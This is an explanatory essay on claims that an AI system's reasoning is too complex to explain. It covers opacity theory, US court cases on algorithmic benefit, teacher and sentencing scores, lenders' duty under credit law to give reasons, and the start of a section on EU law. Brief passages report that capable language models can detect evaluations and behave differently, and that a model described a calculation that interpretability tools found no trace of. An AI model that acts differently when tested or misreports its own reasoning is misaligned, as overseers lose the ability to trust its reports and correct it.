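# Claims that an AI system's reasoning is too complex to explain

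## What the claim says and what would make it true

A complexity claim is a statement that the reasoning behind an AI system's decision is too complex to explain. In a typical case, a bank declines a loan application, the applicant asks why, and the bank replies that the application was assessed by a computer model that is too complex to explain. Public agencies give the same reply about benefits and risk scores, software companies give it about products they sell, and a chatbot may give it about its own answer.

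The bank's reply matters because people use explanations to catch mistakes. An applicant who learns that the bank counted somebody else's unpaid debt can correct the record, and a regulator who learns that race affected the score can act on it. Credit law in the United States requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and European data protection law includes a right to an explanation, though lawyers dispute how far that right extends. If the bank's reply is true in its widest sense, no lender using such a model could meet these requirements. But the reply could mean several things, and some of them are much easier to make true than others.

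### Models, weights and reasoning traces

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A lender's program might add 40 points for a long credit history and subtract 60 for each missed payment. In machine learning, the developer collects many past cases and runs a training procedure that fits a mathematical function to them, as *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes. The fitted function is the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers that determine how much each input raises or lowers the result, alone or in combination with other inputs. Nobody chooses the weights individually, so there is no recorded reason for any of them.

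Some trained models are still interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to follow how each input leads to the output. Examples are a points table and a short list of rules. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) explain that a model is easier to follow when it has few variables, when small changes never cause sudden jumps, and when an extra $1,000 of income, for example, always moves the score by the same amount or at least in the same direction. A model with none of these features fails their minimum test of understanding, which is whether a person can work out in their head what output a given input would produce. They call such a model inscrutable.

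A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes a response piece by piece. It has billions of weights, and looking at them explains little about how it reached an answer. The *Interpretability info sheet* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the units inside such a model to letters of the alphabet. A single letter seldom means anything, and researchers do not know how these letters combine. Many recent language models also write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links marked gains in mathematics, coding and science to systems that spend extra computing power on intermediate steps. Because a trace is in plain language, it looks like the explanation that the weights don't provide. But the trace is itself an output of those weights,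 so experiments are needed to show whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the answer and not merely something plausible.

### Four things the bank may mean

The claim that an AI system's reasoning is too complex to explain doesn't specify who would explain it or to whom. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on the result. The same model can therefore be opaque to an applicant but not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns enough about it.

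The claim leaves out who would explain the decision and to whom. The bank may mean that nobody can explain it, that the bank cannot, that the bank could but the applicant would not understand, or that the bank could but will not. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the starting point for most later work on the subject, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale at which machine learning operates. These correspond to the bank's possible meanings as follows.

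| What the bank means | Source of the opacity | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain it | Scale of the computation | A simpler model, or better methods of analysis |
| We cannot explain it | Any of the three | Depends on why the bank cannot |
| We could, but you would not follow | Lack of expertise | A plainer account, or an expert on the applicant's side |
| We could, but will not | Secrecy | An order to disclose |

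"We cannot" is the ambiguous part of the claim. The vendor that built the model may refuse to let the bank inspect it. The bank may have full access but no employee able to use it. Or the bank may face a limit that would stop anyone. The applicant can learn something about the model from the bank's failure only in the last case.

Outsiders can easily mistake secrecy for complexity because they get no explanation in either case. Müller gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, but a trade secret defence, the argument that an explanation would reveal protected business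 information, prevents them from doing so. Selbst and Barocas note that firms also withhold details because applicants might game the score. Protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming can both be legitimate reasons to withhold an explanation, but neither makes an explanation impossible.

Rost argues, however, that disclosure becomes less effective with the most capable language models, which can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. An evaluator with every weight and training log may still not know what such a model will do in ordinary use.

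People also call a rule complex when the real difficulty is that nobody knows why it works. In Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an "explainable" algorithm?* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten imagines a lender whose model uses the colour of applicants' socks because good studies show that it predicts default. The lender can state the rule exactly in one line, but nobody can say why sock colour predicts default. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive and distinguish them from inscrutable ones, because even a clear description of a rule does not tell anyone whether it is fair to use.

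### Three questions about one loan

It also matters whether the applicant wanted to know the main reasons for this one decision, the general logic the system applies to everyone, or the full mechanism that turned her data into a result.

Suppose she has two missed payments in the past year and the model puts her chance of default at 23 percent. The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent. To find the main reasons, an analyst changes one entry in her application at a time and runs the model again. Adding $5,000 to her income lowers the estimate to 21 percent, so the bank would still refuse. Removing the missed payments lowers it to 14 percent, and the bank would lend. The missed payments were therefore decisive. "Without the missed payments you would have had the loan" is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The analyst found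 it by running the model a few times, without knowing its weights.

The general logic takes more work. It covers which inputs the model uses, how strongly and in which direction each one tends to change the estimate, and where the bank has set its cut-off. The bank can look up the cut-off. For the rest, if the model is not interpretable, the analyst needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes afterwards and which only approximates the model. Because one summary has to cover thousands of applicants, who may be rejected for different reasons, such as missed payments or low income, the approximation may be poor for some of them.

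The full mechanism is the path from her data through every weight to the figure of 23 percent. In one sense the bank already has it, since a computer can print each multiplication. If the bank used a points table, the printout would fit on a page and be enough to answer all three questions, but nobody could understand the printout from a model with millions of weights.

The third question can thus be impossible to answer even when the first is easy. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) bases its argument on this difference. It observes that the law expects a human decision-maker to explain whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, not how signals flowed through neurons. It concludes that AI systems can generally provide the same kind of explanation, though doing so is sometimes burdensome. Felten goes further, arguing that a system can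 be too complex to understand as a whole, but that what-if questions about one person always have an answer.

"Always" is a little strong. A reader who commented on Felten's post objected that some models are erratic, so an analyst who knows the results for an extra $500 and an extra $1,000 of income cannot infer the result for an extra $501. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reply in effect that developers train models to avoid such jumps, because jumps hurt accuracy. An analyst can check any given model for jumps by running the values in between. The harder problem is that the method needs named inputs. Selbst and Barocas point out that credit models mostly have them, because experts choose entries such as length of employment. A photograph has no entry for gender that an analyst could switch, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a fair test would need a second face identical in every other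 respect. A language model that reads an applicant's covering letter poses much the same problem. An analyst can delete a sentence and run the model again, but the deletion changes the letter's tone and length as well as the fact being tested.

### What a testable claim has to state

Nobody can test the claim that "the model is too complex" unless the person making it specifies which of the three questions it concerns, who needs to understand the answer, how accurate the answer has to be, and how much effort counts as too much.

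What needs explaining depends on who is asking. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the people who build a system with the people it affects. In its examples, the builders ask whether the system works as intended, while the people affected ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. An explanation that satisfies the engineers may be useless to an applicant affected by the system's decision, who often needs a shorter one.

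Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a way to measure an explanation's accuracy. They treat the explanation of a loan decision as a simple rule that also predicts decisions, such as "refuse if there are two or more missed payments, otherwise lend". The analyst generates many slightly different versions of the application and counts how often the rule and the model reach the same decision. If they agree on 190 of 200 versions, the explanation is 95 percent accurate near that application. A regulator could then require a certain accuracy in a certain share of cases and allow the model to be more complex in the rest. The measure does not fully test faithfulness, because a rule about missed payments could match the outputs well even if the model was responding to another entry that nearly always changes along with them.

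Many honest claims that an AI system's reasoning is too complex to explain are probably about the resources an explanation requires. Explanations take engineering time, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that an AI system does not keep a record of its decisions unless somebody designs it to. If a bank refused an applicant in March and has since deleted the applicant's data or replaced the model, it cannot run the decision again. The bank may truthfully say that it cannot explain the refusal, but the obstacle is its record-keeping.

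The bank could make its reply testable by saying that its analysts, given full access to the model and a day per application, cannot find a rule of four factors or fewer that matches the model on 90 percent of slight variations of the application. Finding such a rule for one typical application would be strong evidence against this claim. But a failed search would not establish the broader claim that *nobody* can explain the decision, because the analysts may not have been good enough.

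### Who is speaking

The operator, here the bank, knows things that the model doesn't contain, such as the cut-off, the source of the data, and whether a loan officer could overrule the score. It also decided to use the model, and Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, bases the case against complexity claims on that decision. Anyone who deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose and must have had reasons, which others can examine. Kroll concludes that inscrutability is always a choice by the people in control, and calls it malpractice to deploy a technology that is inadequate for its task. This is a strong answer to an operator who claims to know nothing. It helps the applicant less, because a test on 100,000 past customers may justify the model without showing why the bank rejected that applicant. Kroll accepts this, and would rather have operators publish their assumptions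 and tests than explain each result.

Vendors hold the weights and know the training data, the goal they trained for and the results of their own tests, but they may still not know the mechanism. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers cannot say precisely why a generative AI system picks one word over another, or makes a mistake on a task it usually gets right. The admission deserves some weight because Anthropic sells such systems, although the same essay presents research into the inner workings of models as a commercial advantage for the company. Amodei was writing about the full mechanism of very large models, so a vendor of credit scores with forty named inputs cannot rely on his statement. Knowledge is also divided along the supply chain, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe as including data collectors,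 annotators, developers and the firms that build one system into another. Each may truthfully say that it cannot explain an outcome, even where all of them together could.

An AI system can also make this claim about itself. A credit model returns only a number, but a language model can answer questions about its own output. It generates these self-explanations in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees access to the computation being described. Fortune (2025) quoted the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on a model that reported running a calculation, although the company's tools "reveal no evidence at all of this having occurred". If a model can report a calculation that its developer's tools can't detect, it can presumably also call simple reasoning too complex to explain. Such a statement is weak evidence until someone checks it without relying on the model's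 own account.

### How a true claim can deflect oversight

Suppose the bank is right that nobody can follow the model's mechanism. The applicant asked what had counted against her, and the bank could have found out by running the model a few times. Instead, it answered a different question, about the mechanism, and the conversation ended there.

When the claim is true, it also leaves the person with the complaint to work out how the system reached its result. Fernández Llorca and colleagues quote a European Commission expert group on liability, which found that this may be "difficult, very time-consuming and expensive". Where the injured person has to prove fault, that expense protects the party that chose the complicated system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that AI systems should have to provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human, so that decision-makers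 cannot use AI to avoid giving one. They do not want explanations required everywhere. Juries, for example, decide serious matters without giving reasons, and the law has grounds for allowing this.

Not all oversight depends on explanation. An auditor can compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances without looking at the model's weights, and Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its architecture. A bank's model may well be complex, as the bank says, but that is no reason to refuse the auditor its lending records. Approval rates cannot show, however, whether the bank was wrong about a particular applicant. To find that out, the applicant still needs someone to remove her missed payments from the input and run the model again.

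## Court cases and credit rules in the United States

An applicant who gets no explanation can sue, and a court can order the other side to hand over what it has withheld. Most of the cases below are against public agencies. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process, which includes adequate notice and a fair chance to object. Courts count a disability benefit or a teacher's contract as property. Private banks don't owe applicants due process, but federal credit law has required them to give reasons since the 1970s.

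### Disability budgets in Idaho

Through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, Idaho pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The state sets an annual budget for each of about 3,600 participants. In 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply. The ACLU of Idaho's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014) lists cuts of up to 42 percent. One woman lost almost a quarter of her budget although the state's assessment contractor had noted no change in her needs, and the notice she received gave no reason.

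A legal aid lawyer asked the state how it turned an assessment into a dollar figure. Eppink (2023) later told a US Senate committee, in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, that the state's attorneys refused to explain and called the system a trade secret. Participants could appeal, but the ACLU of Idaho complaint alleges that they could see only what the assessor had entered and the resulting budget. In one appeal, the hearing officer claimed no authority to review the method and ruled that the result stood if the department had entered the correct information.

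Thirteen people sued in 2012, in the case now known as *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system. Eppink and the other lawyers received a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the calculation works. An assessor interviews the participant and a relative or guardian, fills in a roughly six-page form, and types the answers into the computer. The software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For a participant named K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining entries. For help with using the toilet, the assessor chooses one of four levels, from "independent" to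 "total support", and a higher level of need brings a larger sum.

This is a points table in dollars, and so an interpretable model, but the officials who ran it could not explain the cuts. According to Eppink, an employee had derived the amounts with statistical software, which predicted participants' spending from their assessment answers and past spending. The department then re-ran the statistics and revised the formulas, and budgets dropped. Officials acknowledged this under oath, but none of them could say why the new version had cut some budgets so severely. Each named a colleague who might know, and the referrals eventually led back to officials who had already been asked.

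The department could have answered part of the question by entering one participant's answers into the old and new spreadsheets and comparing the two line by line to see which amounts had changed. Whether the new amounts were right depended on the data behind them, and the plaintiffs spent more than $40,000 on three experts to find out.

The data were poor. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the department began with 3,512 participant records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. The state argued that 733 were enough for a statistically significant result. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested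 unknown ones and a lack of quality control. The department's own analyst had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented, and having enough records for statistical significance does not correct that.

The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little. Until 2011, participants could ask for a human review, and reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the error rate for the whole programme, since people whose budgets were too small had the most reason to ask. The department abolished the review in the same year as the cuts, and it never checked how many participants had insufficient budgets. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

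Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive participants of their property arbitrarily, which violates due process. The ruling did not depend on whether anyone understood the formulas, so the state would have lost on the same evidence about the data even if it could have explained every line of the spreadsheet.

Secrecy was also an issue with a private publisher's 20-page booklet, in which assessors score what a participant can do. A difference of a few points can change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars, and mistakes were likely because assessors copied the scores onto worksheets by hand. The state let participants look at specific questions and answers but not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher's vice-president stated that copying would cause the company substantial losses and that people might prepare for the test.

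Judge Winmill applied the usual test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, under which a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. He found that the risk of a mistake outweighed the publisher's interest, and added that a protective order, which restricts who may see a document and what they may do with it, could prevent most of the harm. Participants would usually need only the scoring pages and worksheets.

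The litigation also produced an unusually detailed account of what counts as a reason. The judge rejected the state's proposed notices three times. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), he wrote that one version offered only "the general explanation that several factors may have affected their individual budget" and did not identify the combination that had affected each person. To use the distinction from the earlier loan example, the state had described the general logic when participants needed the main reasons for one decision. The federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that a notice must contain the reasons for the action, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

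The third version came closer. One of its tick boxes was for changes the assessor had "observed or verified". Suppose an assessor recorded, based only on someone else's remark, that a man had become better at dressing himself. The assessor could tick the box and add nothing, and the man would not know whose remark to dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho therefore wanted separate boxes for observation and verification, with a space to state how the assessor had verified the change. On this view, a reason has to be specific enough for the person to gather evidence against it.

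Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce plans for testing the tool better, providing access to the booklet, setting written standards for appeals, and finding each participant a suitable representative. He also awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in legal fees. A partial settlement was to give participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the budget formulas and data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho entered its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) on that settlement.

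Disclosure did not lead to a working replacement. Eppink told the senators that the state chose a new assessment whose publisher also wanted to keep its manual from participants, and that the publisher withdrew from Idaho rather than risk disclosure of the manual, which it sold on its website for $130. In 2024 the court tried to speed up the process by appointing a special master, an outside official who helps a judge manage a case. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the state has yet to put a fair system in place.

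### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas replaced human judgement more completely. Nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled Medicaid recipient would get, from 2013 after asking more than 280 questions. *ARChoices*, a presentation by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented recipients, says that from 2016 nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted each person into one of 23 groups and set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The aim was reasonable, since two nurses might well give the same person different hours.

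Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected their hours. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). That ruling did not require him to decide how the algorithm worked or whether anyone could explain it.

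According to The Markup (2020), advocates discovered during the lawsuit that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A recipient with cerebral palsy who had been told only her group and its hours could not have found this error, because the explanation would have described the faulty output correctly. To find it, she would have needed the rule that assigned people to groups and someone able to compare that rule with what the designers had intended.

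The victory was also brief, because in the week of Griffen's ruling the department proposed an emergency rule that allowed the algorithm, and a legislative committee approved it. The state's Supreme Court later overturned a contempt order against the department. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the earlier order by going to the legislature, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. An agency that loses a case over notice can adopt the same system again if it gives proper notice.

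### Teacher ratings in Houston

Unlike Idaho, which had built its own formulas, the Houston school district bought its teacher ratings from SAS, a software company, and had never seen the code. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how the ratings worked between 2011 and 2015. The software, EVAAS, compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. It then divided the resulting score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In three successive years it "exited" 20.3, 24.4 and 25 percent of them.

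SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. When the teachers' lawyers asked for them, the district replied that it did not have them. It had never checked a score or paid anyone else to do so, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. The plaintiffs' expert, who had far greater access to the code than any teacher, also failed to reproduce a score. The district's claim that it could not explain the scores was true because of the contract it had signed, so it is not evidence that the calculation was beyond human understanding.

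Each teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' students, which made the ratings difficult to explain even without secrecy. The district told staff that correcting one teacher's data would require re-running the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's report. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher who wants to verify her own score therefore needs the data behind all the others. A simple formula that ranked people against each other would have the same drawback.

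Smith's main precedent was *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a case about drug tests. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine, and the samples no longer existed when they wanted them retested. An appeals court held that they should have had the chance to do their own tests. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Smith concluded that teachers likewise needed a way to test their own scores, and that Houston's overview of the method and guide to reading the report did not provide one.

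The district objected that the Constitution doesn't entitle anyone to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point". But a teacher at −2.01 and a teacher at −1.99 fell into different categories, so a small error could lead to someone losing their job. The district also argued that due process did not justify exposing SAS's trade secrets and forcing it out of business. Smith agreed, but wrote that when an agency bases such employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

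The teachers lost their other claims, which argued that the scores were biased and unstable and so had no rational connection to good teaching. One of their own experts conceded that scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method from whether that method measures good teaching, two questions that complaints about algorithms often confuse. The teachers could insist on the means to check the calculation, but the Constitution gave them little protection against a poor method.

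Smith refused to dismiss the due process claim, which would have gone to trial, but the parties settled before a final judgment. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in fees and expenses, according to AFT, the teachers' national union.

### Sentencing scores and DNA software

Criminal defendants have more to lose than teachers, but they have not always won more access. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, whose vendor would not reveal how it weighted its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score and that the score had not determined the outcome. It also required future scores to come with a written warning to judges that, among other things, the vendor has kept the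 weighting secret. The court did not settle how well COMPAS predicts, and researchers have since studied this by comparing it with much simpler models.

The two cases came out differently largely because the scores carried different weight. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas cites *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor". The Houston school district made the same argument, saying that a hearing officer might or might not consider the rating. Smith rejected it because the district's policy listed low scores as a ground for ending contracts. On this reasoning, an operator can defend a secret score by showing that people often depart from it, but not merely by having a human sign the decision. Loomis's ability to check his inputs is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the Arkansas recipients could have confirmed all 280 answers without finding the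 vendor's error.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered a claim that a program's source code would take too long to review. The prosecution relied on TrueAllele, which analyses DNA mixtures from several people and calculates how strongly they point to a suspect. When the defence asked to examine the source code, the vendor's founder replied that it had about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years.

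The vendor's arithmetic is correct: the total is 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. But this assumes that one person reads every line in order. Programmers looking for faults usually read the parts relevant to the question, run the program on cases with known answers, and check the records of earlier bugs. Several reviewers can also divide the work. The court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code and development records under a protective order. The vendor had at least given a task, a speed and a total, so others could check and dispute its claim, which they could not have done if it had only called the code "too complex to review".

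### Large companies

At a March 2022 hearing in a privacy lawsuit, a court-appointed special master asked two Facebook engineers where the company stored all the data it held about a user. One answered that he did not believe any single person could say, and that it would take a large team effort to find out. The engineers added that the company wrote few design documents and that the code often served as its own documentation. Unlike a bank that has deleted its records, Facebook still had the information, so a complete explanation may have been possible even though nobody had yet put one together. The engineers were discussing data storage rather than a model's reasoning, but companies describe AI systems in similar terms.

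Families of patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer cut off care based on the program's estimates instead of doctors' judgement. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families proceed with two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim depends on whether the insurer had promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. A court can answer that from documents and testimony about who decided, even if nobody can explain how the program arrived at its estimates.

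In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software screened them out because of their age. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the claim together. In July, she ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on certain AI features for scoring and screening candidates. The applicants needed that list because rejected candidates usually do not know which software an employer used. The list identifies who used the features, a question that comes before how the features ranked anyone.

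### The reasons a lender must give

A lender must give reasons for certain credit decisions even if no one sues. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, described the duty to give reasons in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The duty applies whenever a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must then give the applicant a written statement of specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get one.

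The statement must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The regulation and its official interpretations specify which statements are insufficient. The examples below apply these rules to the applicant with two missed payments.

| What the lender writes | Does it meet the duty? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No |
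| "You did not meet our internal standards" | No |
| The closest item on a sample form, when the model used something else | No |
| "Two missed payments in the past year", when they were the principal reason | Yes |
| "Age of automobile", when the model scored it and it was a principal reason | Yes, even if its connection with repayment is unclear |

A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In Ed Felten's example, where a lender's model used the colour of people's socks, the lender would only have to write "colour of socks". The duty covers the main reasons for one decision, not the model's general logic or full mechanism, so a bank that can't follow its model's weights may still be able to comply.

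The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. The CFPB notes that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The factors that lowered a score may differ from the reasons for a refusal. For example, an applicant might have a middling score because her accounts are new, but be refused the loan because her income is too low for the amount she wants.

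Congress had several purposes in requiring notices. Lenders find it harder to discriminate when they know they will have to explain their decisions. Applicants learn what to improve and can correct a lender who relied on wrong information. A notice serves these purposes only if it is accurate. If it cites income when the model's decision was based on an unpaid debt, the applicant will try to solve the wrong problem.

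### The circular on complex algorithms and its withdrawal

In the circular, the CFPB said that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The law applies equally to every credit decision, whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense", meaning that a court should not accept it as an excuse.

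This position does not require anyone to prove that a model is explainable. A lender may use a model for credit decisions only if it can give accurate reasons for them, and it must then give those reasons. Otherwise, the lender with the least intelligible model would owe its applicants the least explanation, which would reward the wrong behaviour. Kroll's argument that operators are responsible for choosing an inscrutable system leads to much the same rule. The rule disadvantages lenders, and possibly borrowers, if a model that nobody can explain would have predicted repayment better. The circular did not discuss whether such a model exists for ordinary credit data, which is an empirical question.

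The circular also does not specify how a lender should establish that a reason is accurate. According to a footnote, some lenders use post-hoc explanations, but they must be able to validate these approximations, which may be impossible when a model is less interpretable. Because the circular sets no required method, error rate or sample size, two lenders with the same model could apply different methods, send the same applicant different reasons, and both believe they had complied.

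On 9 May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, announced the withdrawal of 67 guidance documents, including this circular, effective three days later. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents borrowers' interests, reports that the agency objected to guidance in general as a burden on industry and planned to review each document (NCLC, 2025). The agency did not criticise the circular's reading of the law. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025), the agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

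Every rule in the table above comes from the act, Regulation B or the official interpretations, none of which changed. The circular had applied those rules to complex algorithms, but as guidance it never had the force of law. There is no longer an official statement that complexity is no excuse. A lender could now argue the contrary in court, but it would need support from a statute that requires specific reasons and has no exception for difficult technology. NCLC expects courts to judge the circular's reasoning on its merits, as they would have done before. America's Credit Unions, which represents lenders and has the opposite interest, still advised its members to be cautious about changing their practices because states and individuals could sue.

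Enforcement of the duty has changed more than the duty itself. The CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcing the guidance during its review, and NCLC says the agency is leaving enforcement largely to others. An applicant who suspects that her notice is inaccurate is poorly placed to do a federal examiner's job, because she has no access to the model and the examiner could demand it.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself in 2026, and on 29 October two organisations sued to stop the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, that the CFPB narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted certain credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removed liability for policies that have discriminatory effects without a legitimate business justification. None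 of these changes affects the duty to give reasons. This list comes from a press release rather than the text of the rule, but opponents of the changes would have had good reason to mention a weaker notice duty.

The third change does affect how an applicant can use a reason. Suppose a lender's model scores the age of an applicant's car, the lender states this in the notice, and the factor excludes far more Black applicants than white ones without improving predictions of repayment. Under the earlier regulation, the applicant could have used those facts to argue that the policy was unlawful even if nobody had intended to discriminate. If the 2026 changes survive the lawsuit, Regulation B will still entitle her to the reason but will no longer support that argument.

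### How systems come to court

The share of bad systems among these famous cases can't be used to estimate the share among all systems in use, because the cases are not a representative sample. A system reaches court when it harms people badly enough for them to complain and they find a lawyer who has time. Eppink called it a lucky coincidence that the Idaho participants had found one, and the team's lawyers and paralegals then worked more than 2,000 hours on the case. A smaller loss, spread over people who never learn that software was involved, would probably not have led to a lawsuit. Lawsuits may also end without a published opinion, because plaintiffs may drop the case if disclosure reveals a sound system, and the operator may settle if it reveals an embarrassing one.

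The technology was also simple by current standards. Idaho used a spreadsheet, Arkansas a sorting rule, and Houston a statistical model of test scores. None of these courts examined a neural network, the type of model behind language models. Experts with access to the Idaho formulas could trace every dollar. If a court ordered the operator of a large neural network to make the same disclosure, experts would receive a file of weights and might still be unable to say why the network had reached a particular result. The Idaho case is therefore not evidence that every system described as too complex to explain is actually simple.

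In Idaho, every responsible official failed under oath to explain a decision, although the model behind it was a list of sums to add and subtract. Many people would take such a failure as a sign of great complexity, but one well-documented case is enough to refute that as a general assumption. An operator's inability to explain a system is therefore poor evidence about the system until someone has looked at it.

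The courts did not need to decide whether these systems could be explained. Judge Smith could reject secret teacher ratings without seeing the code, and Judge Winmill could rule against Idaho's tool because of its data. To learn how often AI systems really are too complex to explain, someone has to examine systems that plaintiffs did not select. Regulators can do that on their own initiative, but they also often start with a complaint, as New York's regulator did with the Apple Card.

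## European courts and laws on the right to an explanation

People in the European Union can ask, without suing, how an automated decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets anyone ask a company or public body what data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), the organisation must also say whether it makes automated decisions about the person and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, unless the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law permits it.

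For years, lawyers disputed whether these articles create a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in its non-binding preamble, and "the logic involved" could mean only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled much of the dispute in two cases about credit scores.

### When a score counts as a decision

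The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that collects data on people's debts and payments and sells credit scores to banks, shops and phone companies. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave OQ the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

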